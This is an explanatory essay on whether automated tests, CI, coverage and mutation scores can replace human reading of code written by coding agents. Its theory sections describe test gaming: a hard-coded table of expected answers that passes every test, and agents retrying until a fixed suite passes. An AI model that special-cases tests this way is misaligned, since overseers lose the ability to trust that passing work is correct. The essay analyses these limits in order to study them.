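# Automated tests and continuous integration as substitutes for human understanding of code

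## How code comes to be accepted without being read

Automated tests are small programs that run a larger program and check that it behaves as its developers intend. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds a program and runs such checks on every proposed change. Programmers devised both when people wrote the code and read one another's. Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and repeat until they determine that a programming task is done. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called the growth of these agents that year's most important trend in language models. An agent can produce changes faster than anyone reads them, and developers have begun to accept its code because the tests pass. Whether this is reasonable depends on what reading the code accomplished and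 how much of that tests can do.

### Tests, review and continuous integration

A web shop might have a function that applies discounts. A test could call the function with a price of 100 and a discount of 20 percent, then check that the result is 80. The line that checks the result is the assertion, and the test fails if the function returns anything else. Willison describes the pattern as putting the system into a known starting state, exercising the change, and asserting that it worked. He adds that the test should fail if somebody removes the change. A test that passes either way gives no information about the change. Some programmers write the failing test before the code, which they call test-driven development.

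A unit test checks one small piece of code on its own, as in the example. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the discount function and the database that holds the prices. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would, by putting a product in the basket, entering a voucher and checking the total on the page. All of a program's tests make up its test suite. Most of the suite usually has nothing to do with the new feature and is there to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

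CI came out of Extreme Programming, a 1990s method that asked teams to combine their work at least daily. Trunk Based Development's *Continuous Integration (CI)* reports that Kent Beck was using it on a Chrysler project in 1996, and Agile Alliance dates CruiseControl, the tool that made it popular, to 2001. Many teams have since stopped running their own CI servers and rent the service instead. thoughtbot's *Continuous Integration* describes one software company that made this change.

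In the original routine, a person was involved at every step. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2006) describes a developer who copies the shared code, changes the program and its tests, builds and tests on her own machine, merges in her colleagues' latest changes, tests again and only then commits. A separate machine then repeats the build and the tests. The aim was to catch clashes between two people's work within hours. Fowler thought the tests would catch enough bugs to be worth having but would certainly miss some. According to Trunk Based Development, developers' own habits were supposed to ensure quality, and the server only verified it. Continuous integration therefore began as a second check on work its author already understood, but when agents write the code it is often the first check and sometimes the only one.

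The other safeguard was code review. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main code, and the CI result appears beside it. Colleagues comment on the changed lines, and a maintainer, a person responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the change. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, traces the practice to the inspections that Fagan formalised in 1976, in which groups went through code line by line in long meetings. Modern review is informal, tool-based and part of the daily routine.

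### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one such agent, divides the loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. Suppose the shop takes its member discount off twice. The repair then runs roughly like this:

1. A person describes the fault in a sentence or two.
2. The agent runs the test suite, searches for the files that deal with discounts and reads them.
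3. It edits the files, and perhaps adds a test for the double discount.
4. It runs the tests. If some fail, the error output goes back into the model, which edits again.
5. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request.
6. The CI service builds the program afresh and runs the whole suite.
7. Somebody merges the change.

A human programmer doing the same job would have read code at step 2, to learn how discounts worked, and again at step 3, while writing the repair. If the tests failed at step 4, the programmer would have gone back to the code to find out why. A second person would have read the result between steps 6 and 7. When an agent does the job, a person can still read the code at any of these points, but the loop finishes even if no one does.

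Whether people read code before accepting it depends partly on the tool's settings. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each file edit and each command, so a person at least has the edit on the screen. In recent versions, terminal sessions start by default in a different mode, in which an automatic classifier checks most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. This protects the machine and the data but seems to offer little protection against incorrect code, such as a discount function that gives the wrong result.

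Trying out the result is usually the last check that people give up. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a "like" button: the agent edits the code, runs the tests and hands the work back for a person to check manually. The guide also explains how to write down those manual steps so that the agent can do more of them. OpenAI has handed over the review as well. Its *Harness engineering* describes engineers who state a task and let the agent open the pull request. The agent reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, responds to feedback from people and agents, and repeats this until all the reviewing agents approve. The security company StrongDM goes furthest, with a rule in McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) that humans must neither write nor review code.

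### What reviewers look for, and what they find

Automated tests and continuous integration should be compared with real reviewers rather than ideal ones. To study reviewers at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted by hand 570 comments from 200 review discussions.

Asked why they review code, 44 percent of the programmers put finding defects first, and 39 percent put improving the code first, meaning matters such as readability, consistency and unused code. (The first places add up to more than the 873 programmers, so some must have given more than one.) In the review comments, however, improvements made up 29 percent and defects 14 percent. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" clause; six comments concerned high-level problems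 and five concerned security. Reviewers' questions about what a change was for, together with answers from the programmers who made it, were the second-largest category, ahead of defects.

Judging by these figures, a team that stops reading code would miss fewer additional bugs than it might expect, and Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on review for quality assurance. But the number of comments is a poor measure of review's value, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about naming. Much of the discussion also took place in person and went unrecorded. One manager thought that having to explain code to peers improved it, perhaps more than the comments did, and that benefit presumably disappears when a program writes the code. The study also covers only one company, long before coding agents existed.

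Its finding about understanding has probably held up best. The programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent needed longer to review files they did not know, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers find subtle faults when they already know the code, and they come to know it partly by reviewing it. If a team reads no code for a year and then decides to review one dangerous change carefully, it will have no reviewers who know the code.

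Many teams reviewed code poorly before agents arrived. Sudbery's 2025 slides, *Continuous Integration Not What They Meant*, quote Dragan Stepanović on "LGTM syndrome", named after the approval "looks good to me", in which reviewers have less incentive to do the job properly as pull requests get bigger. Agents make big pull requests easy to produce, and no ordinary review can cover a change that adds a million lines, like the 2026 rewrite of the JavaScript runtime Bun.

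### What it means to understand a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Peter Naur, 1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge rather than the program text. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In Naur's view, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond any documentation. The programmer can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and what the program leaves out. The programmer can also say why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see which of the program's existing functions it resembles, and so where it belongs.

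Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and group A's personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that would have wrecked the design and did not use facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

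Nothing in the story suggests that group B's patches would have failed a test. Naur points out that if one looks only at a program's text and outward behaviour, there are usually many correct ways to make a change, but only some of them fit the theory. An ordinary test checks outward behaviour, so it will pass a correct change whether or not it fits the theory.

Naur's second anecdote concerns the fault-finders of a 200,000-line industrial monitoring system, who worked almost entirely from their own knowledge of it and the annotated code. The two anecdotes make the phenomenon believable but are little evidence of how common it is. Naur also makes a stronger claim, that a theory cannot be written down and exists only in people. His premise is that nobody can state rules for recognising the relevant similarities, any more than for recognising faces. Programs now recognise faces without anyone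 having stated the rules, so the inference that only people can hold a theory looks weaker than it did in 1985. Perhaps an agent can hold something like a theory of a program while it works. But each new session of Claude Code starts without the previous conversation, and what carries over is the code and written notes, which Naur thought insufficient.

His argument also weakens the case for review. He held that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its text and documentation alone, and that newcomers must work alongside people who already have it. If an agent wrote the program and nobody followed the work, there is no group A to ask, and reading the code afterwards would not fully make up for that. The programmer Armin Ronacher made a milder version of the argument in July 2026, in a passage reproduced in Willison's *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*. Ronacher says that changing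 a colleague's storage layer used to require reading their code and asking questions. This was slow, and he grants that much of the slowness was waste, but says some of it was how two people came to share an understanding of the system.

### Turnbull and Willison

Doug Turnbull, who teaches courses on search software, argued in March 2026 that tests are becoming the source code. Agents "compile" programs from the tests, and the program becomes a black box, like the machine code from an ordinary compiler, which hardly anyone reads. People focus on deciding what counts as correct output. In his view, when an agent gets something wrong, somebody left out a requirement and can fix the problem by adding another test.

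Turnbull's position is more qualified than the slogan. He estimates that an agent can produce a plausible program that is 90 percent correct without any tests, because the model supplies a default idea of what, for example, a login page should do. He calls the result "instant legacy code", which a team has in effect inherited and would rather avoid. The team then adds tests from the outside inwards, starting with the most important functions, and may never get to the rest. The comparison with a compiler is therefore rather loose, because a compiler takes its instructions from the source, while much of the behaviour of the program Turnbull describes comes from the model's defaults and isn't covered by any test.

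Willison argued in December 2025 that a developer's job is to deliver code with proof that it works. In his view, the developer must test the change by hand and see it work, and must also include an automated test with it. Agents should do both on their own work first, but a person still has to answer for the result because a computer cannot be held accountable.

He does not, however, ask anyone to read every line. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that by May he had stopped doing so himself, even for production code, and felt guilty about it. He compared the agent to another team in a large company, whose image-resizing service people use without reading its code until something breaks. The comparison bothered him because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and because each time unread code works, it becomes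 easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. In August he wrote that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

Turnbull and Willison both accept that unread code will go into use, but they disagree about what must replace the reading. Turnbull relies on tests, and on more tests where those fall short. Willison also wants a person who has watched the program work and will take responsibility for it. He has grown warier of test suites as a sign of care, because he can now produce a project with comprehensive tests in half an hour and cannot tell from looking at it whether it is any good. He would rather know that somebody has used the program daily for two weeks.

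Reading code serves three functions that any substitute must take over. One is finding faults. For example, a reader may notice that the shop's discount function returns a negative price when two vouchers add up to more than the total, a case nobody wrote a test for.

Another is confirming that the code does what was wanted. The shop may have promised members that they could use vouchers on top of their discount. If the agent thought members should get only the larger of the two and wrote its tests to match, every test would pass even though the change is wrong.

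The last is keeping the code easy to change and repair. This includes sharing knowledge among colleagues, because when the tax rules change, somebody has to know where the discounts are calculated and why they are calculated there. A passing test suite gives little indication of whether anyone knows this. The missing knowledge becomes apparent when the program has to change, or when it breaks at night and the person on call opens the file for the first time.

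## Theory: what a passing test suite can establish

The web shop also charges for delivery. Orders of 50 or more ship free. On smaller orders, parcels up to and including 2 kg cost 5 and heavier ones cost 9. A coding agent has written a function that works out the fee from the parcel's weight and the value of the order, and the function has three tests:

- A 1 kg parcel in an order worth 20 must cost 5.
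- A 3 kg parcel in an order worth 20 must cost 9.
- A 1 kg parcel in an order worth 60 must cost 0.

Every fee has a test, and a developer in a hurry might accept the function once all three pass. This version passes them:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, order):
    if order > 50:
        return 0
    if weight < 2:
        return 5
    return 9
```

It contains two mistakes. An order of exactly 50 should ship free, but the program charges for it. A parcel of exactly 2 kg should cost 5, and the program charges 9. No test uses either value. (Researchers measure such gaps by planting small faults on purpose and counting how many the tests catch, which gives the suite's mutation score.) The next program is worse, and it passes too:

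```
answers = {(1, 20): 5, (3, 20): 9, (1, 60): 0}

def delivery_fee(weight, order):
    return answers[(weight, order)]
```

This is a table of the three expected answers, and it stops with an error for any other order. It is an extreme case of special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right answer for the tested inputs without solving the general task. A fourth test would expose it, but adding that test's answer to the table would make all the tests pass again, and a table like this can be written for any finite list of tests.

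Programmers seldom worried about this, because no colleague would hand in the table. They trusted a passing suite partly because they assumed the code's author had tried to implement the rule and might have made a mistake.

### Dijkstra's limit

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all had to be right. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

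Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the program's structure. Someone who compares `weight < 2` with "up to and including 2 kg" and notices the discrepancy has checked that line for every parcel the shop will ever send, which no number of sampled tests can do. Dijkstra wanted programs built so that such arguments, and eventually proofs, would be short enough for people to make, though he granted that nobody could write out a proof for every simple loop.

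He also worried about program size. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. If a program has a thousand components, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the whole program has only a 37 percent chance. The calculation is the same whether confidence in each component comes from reading it or testing it.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to his limit. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them does prove it correct. The delivery function nearly qualifies. With weights to the gram up to 30 kg and order values to the cent up to 1,000, there are three billion combinations. A computer that checks a million a second would finish in 50 minutes, but it would need the correct fee for each combination to compare against.

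### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In the three delivery tests, the oracle is the expected fee in each assertion, which somebody took from the shop's rules. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, found that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in judging the outputs. Judging outputs is inherently difficult for some programs, which Elaine Weyuker described in 1982 as programs that people write to find an answer and would not need if they already knew it.

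Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle can lead to a false pass, in which a wrong change passes every test. An incomplete one leads to false rejections. For example, a test that requires the text "Delivery: 5.00" fails a correct program that prints "5.00 delivery". In general, no usable oracle is both sound and complete.

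Some oracles take almost no effort to write. A crash is nearly always wrong, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, mostly relies on crashes to detect bugs. Checking only for crashes would miss a program that runs normally but wrongly charges 9 for a 2 kg parcel.

Regression tests use another easily obtained oracle, the program's own past behavior. Barr and colleagues observe that this assumes the previous version did everything correctly. Some tools generate assertions by recording what the old version does. If the shop has overcharged for 2 kg parcels for years, tests made this way will pass only if the overcharge remains. If the shop raises its threshold for free delivery to 70, the test with an order of 60 will still check for the old delivery fee, which is now wrong. The CI service will report a failure, and someone has to know about the new threshold to see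 that the test is wrong and the code is correct.

Some evidence casts doubt on whether a person could check the expectations and leave the code unread. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and proposes rules that held in every run. People then have to discard the rules that held only by accident. In a study by Staats and colleagues, cited by Barr and colleagues, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from Java programs. Rules inferred from runs differ from tests written by an agent, but the person's task is similar, because both require approving a plausible expectation that a machine has proposed.

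When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last source of information about correct behavior is a person who knows what the program is for. That person can supply the knowledge through a specification, tests or a review, but running a test suite can't produce it.

### What random testing can show

A tester who gives up on certainty can still establish something useful. Let p be the failure rate, the share of real orders for which the function gives a wrong fee. Suppose the tester draws n orders at random from real use and checks the fee on each. One order passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this probability to 5 percent:

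(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. The program could still have faults, and a shop with 10,000 orders a day could still be charging ten wrong fees daily. The approximation is inaccurate for very small n, and the exact upper bound for three tests is 63 percent. The delivery function's three tests therefore could not have ruled out a program that gets most orders wrong, even if they had been chosen at random.

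The bound holds for a program of any size, by any author, whether or not anyone has read it, and no code reviewer can offer a comparable figure. This is probably the best theoretical argument for accepting unread code based on its tests. However, the failure rate counts every failure equally. A fault that affects one order in 100,000 would go undetected in 3,000 random tests 97 percent of the time, even if it charged the customer a thousand times over.

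### Very high reliability

Some software needs a much lower failure rate than 0.1 percent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate the reliability that designers demand of systems such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is over a million years with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

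Butler and Finelli also considered cycles of testing and repair, in which developers run a program until it fails, fix the cause and start again with new inputs. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are relatively modest.

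A web shop needs only modest reliability. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 random tests, which a computer can run on the delivery function in well under a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrinks to about 16 months. So for much of the code that agents write, testing time isn't the main obstacle.

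The assumptions behind the bound are a bigger problem. The tests must be drawn at random from real use and be independent of one another and of how the program was made, and the oracle must be correct.

### The bound in the agent's loop

Developers usually choose test cases rather than drawing them at random. Well-chosen cases can work better than random ones, because a tester who suspects a mistake at the boundary will try exactly 2 kg straight away. But developers cannot then infer the failure rate from the number of tests, so 3,000 passes in a hand-picked suite do not show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may well choose poorly, because a model that overlooked orders of exactly 50 when it wrote the function has no special reason to test one.

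Independence fails when an agent revises its code until a fixed set of tests passes. The formula (1 − p)^n applies to a program finished before anyone drew the tests. The table of answers is certain to pass its tests whatever its failure rate on other orders, so passing them is no evidence about that rate. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence even if the agent never special-cases anything. Suppose every version it writes is wrong for 10 percent of orders, and there are 20 fixed tests. One version has a 12 percent chance of passing them all. If the agent can make 20 attempts, and they fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes all the tests is about 93 percent.

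Repair still helps, because a programmer or agent that finds the cause of a failure usually fixes many untested cases along with the tested one. The falling failure rates in Butler and Finelli's data show this. In the cycle they describe, however, the developers ran the program on new inputs after each repair. The equivalent for an agent is a set of held-out tests, which it cannot run while it works. If the agent sees the results and tries again, those tests are no longer held out, and evaluating the next attempt requires newly drawn tests. Later experiments measure how much this matters in practice.

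The oracle fails if the model has misunderstood the rule and written its tests to match, as with the vouchers and the member discount. For the delivery function, that could mean a test that expects a 2 kg parcel to cost 9. More tests from the same model will not help. What they measure is how often the code disagrees with the oracle. Call that rate d, and let q be the share of orders for which the oracle itself is wrong. Whenever the program gives a wrong fee, either it disagrees with the oracle or the oracle is wrong too, so

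p ≤ d + q

A long run of random passes pushes the bound on d towards zero and leaves q where it was.

### Errors that separate programs share

An obvious way to reduce q is to have another person or model write the program again from the same specification, then have a computer compare their outputs on millions of inputs. Researchers call the second program a pseudo-oracle. N-version programming uses the same idea in running systems, where several versions compute each result and the system accepts the majority answer. Both methods work best if separately written programs rarely go wrong on the same input.

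*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

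Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs, so all were within the 1.5 percent bound that the 3/n rule gives for 200 passes. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

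About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision. More than one had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips but leave misconceptions that many people share. If so, a second program would help least with the faults that are hardest to find.

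They limited their conclusions because they had studied only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's work experience. They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory of independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. A second version can still expose the half of the faults that appeared in only one program.

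In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents. According to Shape of Code, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that many of the same inputs caused failures in all three languages, so asking for the second version in another language may not help much.

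The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but so did programs written by people in later studies, and the models may have been trained on the specification, which has been in print since 1986. Neither experiment had a single model write both a program and its tests. The overlap would probably be larger in that case, since the code and the tests come from the same training and often from the same session.

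## Coverage and mutation score: statistical studies of test suites

If nobody reads the code, somebody still has to judge whether its tests are good. Reading the tests is impractical when an agent can write hundreds of them as quickly as it writes the program, so developers rely on two automated measurements that require no information about what the program is for. Coverage is the share of the program that the tests execute, and the mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that they catch.

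### Coverage

Here is the delivery function again, with its two mistakes corrected:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, order):
    if order >= 50:
        return 0
    if weight <= 2:
        return 5
    return 9
```

Statement coverage, which many programmers call line coverage, counts the statements that the tests run. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions:

statement coverage = statements executed / all executable statements

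branch coverage = decision outcomes reached / all decision outcomes

The three tests from the last section run all five statements in the body of the function. They also reach all four branch outcomes, true and false for each of the two "if" statements. Statement and branch coverage are therefore both 100 percent, as they were for the version with the two mistakes.

Stricter measures look inside a decision. Suppose the shop also gives free delivery to anyone with a voucher, so that the first decision becomes `order >= 50 or voucher`. It now has two conditions. An order worth 60 and an order worth 20, both without a voucher, are enough for full branch coverage of that line, although no test has ever used a voucher. Modified condition coverage requires every combination of conditions, which takes 2^n tests for n conditions, or four here. Aviation engineers use a cheaper relative called modified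 condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires a pair of tests for each condition, in which changing that condition alone changes the decision:

MC/DC = conditions shown to change the decision on their own / all conditions

The two orders show this for the order value only, so MC/DC is 50 percent. A third test, with an order worth 20 and a voucher, raises it to 100 percent. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests.

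A test can execute a line without checking its result. If someone deleted the assertions from all three delivery tests, coverage would stay at 100 percent, and the tests would pass on any program that did not crash.

### Mutation score

A mutation testing tool copies the program many times and makes one small change in each copy, which turns it into a mutant. It then runs the test suite on every mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. Some mutants do exactly what the original does, so no test can kill them. Researchers call them equivalent and leave them out:

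mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Six mutants of the delivery function give these results with the three tests:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `order >= 50` becomes `order > 50` | survives |
| `weight <= 2` becomes `weight < 2` | survives |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | killed |
| `return 9` becomes `return 10` | killed |
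| `weight <= 2` becomes `weight > 2` | killed |

The score is four out of six, or 67 percent. The two survivors are the mistakes that the tests missed in the last section. A test with a parcel of exactly 2 kg kills one, and a test with an order of exactly 50 kills the other. Adding both raises the score to 100 percent. If the tests had no assertions, the score would be zero, so mutation testing detects tests that run code without checking its results, which coverage does not.

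However, both measures assess tests only against the code that exists. If the shop charges 4 extra for delivery to islands and the agent forgot this rule, the missing code can't be executed or mutated, so the five tests still get full marks.

The table of three expected answers from the last section gets an even higher mutation score. Changing any number in the table makes one of the original three tests fail, so the score is 100 percent, compared with 67 percent for the correct function. If a program does only what its tests check, the tests will detect every mutant.

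### Equivalent mutants and cost

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A loop adds one to a counter and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" has no effect, because the loop still stops at 10. No algorithm can recognise all such cases. When a mutant survives, somebody has to read the code to decide whether a test is missing or the change is harmless, so a team can't use mutation testing to avoid reading code.

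The method also takes a lot of computing time. One of the programs in their study, the Closure compiler, produced 30,779 mutants. Running a five-minute test suite once on each would take a single machine more than 100 days. Tools reduce this time by running only the tests that reach the changed line, but a large company still can't mutate all its code.

### Whether high scores go with finding faults

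Inozemtseva and Holmes wanted to know whether suites with higher coverage find more faults because of their coverage or only because they contain more tests. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and made 31,000 suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests, in sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

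They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that the suite with higher coverage kills more mutants in 90 percent of pairs. When they ignored the number of tests, τ between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of equal size, it generally fell to moderate levels. It fell further when they counted only the mutants in code that a suite executed, a measure of how thoroughly the suite checks the code it runs. For the date library Joda Time, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero.

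They concluded that low coverage can help identify poorly tested parts of a program, but that high coverage does not mean a suite is effective, and that teams should not use a coverage figure as a quality target. One weakness is that they counted every mutant the full suite missed as equivalent to the original program. In one program, these were 35 percent of the mutants, and some were probably missed because of real gaps in the tests.

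The study also used mutants in place of real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this substitution against 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, it compared two versions of the developers' test suite, one with a test that exposes the fault and one without. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants.

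The new test killed additional mutants for 73 percent of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 would have needed stronger or additional kinds of mutant, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. For the remaining 63, Just and colleagues could find no suitable kind of mutant. When the new test executed no new code, it killed only two more mutants on average, out of 230,000 across the study. A team could therefore have a mutation score in the high nineties and still lack a test that would expose a real fault.

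Just and colleagues also tried three tools that generate tests automatically. The tools had the advantage of working from the corrected programs, which nobody has when testing unread code. Together, the 35,141 suites they generated still detected only 198 of the 357 faults. Suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more faults, and mutation score was a better guide to fault detection than statement coverage.

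### The dispute over suite size

Just and colleagues had not held the number of tests constant. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) held it constant in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. They left out 126 Java faults because the experiment would have taken more than an hour per test suite. For each fault, they pooled the available tests and drew 10,000 random suites of each size. Correlations between mutation score and fault detection were mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

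Papadakis and colleagues consider mutants good guides for improving a test suite, even though the mutation score predicts fault detection poorly. They also compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites found the fault significantly more often for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, with average improvements of 11 and 46 percent respectively. For 93 Java faults, they found no significant improvement.

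Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that the low correlations came largely from the method. The colleagues included Reid Holmes and René Just, who between them had worked on both of the 2014 studies. Their objection was partly practical, since developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a defect, and the number of tests follows from that. Developers do not set out to write exactly 30 tests and then pick them at random.

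Their statistical objection is more serious. A suite either finds a given fault or does not, and a correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If a share p of the suites finds the fault, and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the point on it that separates the share p from the rest. For p = 0.5 the maximum is about 0.80, for p = 0.9 it is 0.58, and for p = 0.99 it is only 0.27.

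In random samples, p is often close to 0 or 1. One fault in the Closure compiler had a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which exposed it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool leaves out any given one of those 23 tests with probability 0.9, so it leaves out all of them with a probability of roughly 0.9^23, or 9 percent. The remaining 91 percent of suites find the fault whatever their mutation score, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. For a fault in the charting library JFreeChart, 42 percent of the tests exposed it. Practically every suite found that fault, and the correlation was zero at the fixed sizes Chen and colleagues list. This zero results from the sampling and doesn't show whether mutants are useful.

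The objection seems right, but only its practical part applies to both size-controlled studies. The statistical limit applies to Papadakis and colleagues, who correlated scores with a yes-or-no result, but not to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a continuous measure, the share of mutants killed.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a developer who adds tests one at a time, choosing each because it covers something new or kills a new mutant. Both methods beat random suites of equal size. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until there was nothing left to cover, and starting with coverage and then switching to mutants worked best. The simulation drew on developers' tests with correct expectations, including at least one test for each fault that exposed it. It therefore supports using the measures to choose among good tests, but neither it nor the other studies establish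 what score is high enough to accept a program.

### Mutants in code review at Google and Meta

Google combines coverage and mutants in roughly this way. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), full mutation testing is computationally infeasible at Google's scale. The system, which Goran Petrović and Marko Ivanković described, mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that tests already cover, with at most one mutant per line. It also uses developers' past reactions to leave out mutants they would probably find pointless.

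*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google's system then randomly selects surviving mutants, up to seven times the number of files in the change, and shows them to the change's author and reviewers in the review tool. The number is limited because developers might stop using the system if understanding the mutants took too much effort. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), which describes a similar system at Facebook, reports that Google had earlier tested 1.1 million mutants and shown 150,000 to developers.

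*Sentinel* (2021) points out that Petrović and Ivanković do not use the mutation score to judge a test suite, because their system generates only a small selection of the possible mutants. Google, perhaps the company with the most experience of mutation testing, instead uses it in code review. The system shows surviving mutants to people already reviewing the change, so that they can consider whether a test should detect the difference in the line's behavior.

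Google has also stopped treating every uncovered line as equally important. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises its method, Productive Coverage. An evaluation in four programming languages found that developers liked it and that both the tests and the efficiency of code review improved.

Alternatively, a team can give the surviving mutants to a language model and have it write the missing tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that generates tests from mutants. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) presents MUTGEN, a research tool that gives the model feedback about the mutants and has it write further tests over several rounds. MUTGEN reached mutation scores of about 89 percent on two sets of small Java programs, higher than those of a leading conventional test generator. A team can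 now get a high score without anyone reading the code or the tests, so it is more important to know what a high score indicates.

### Scores for tests that a model wrote

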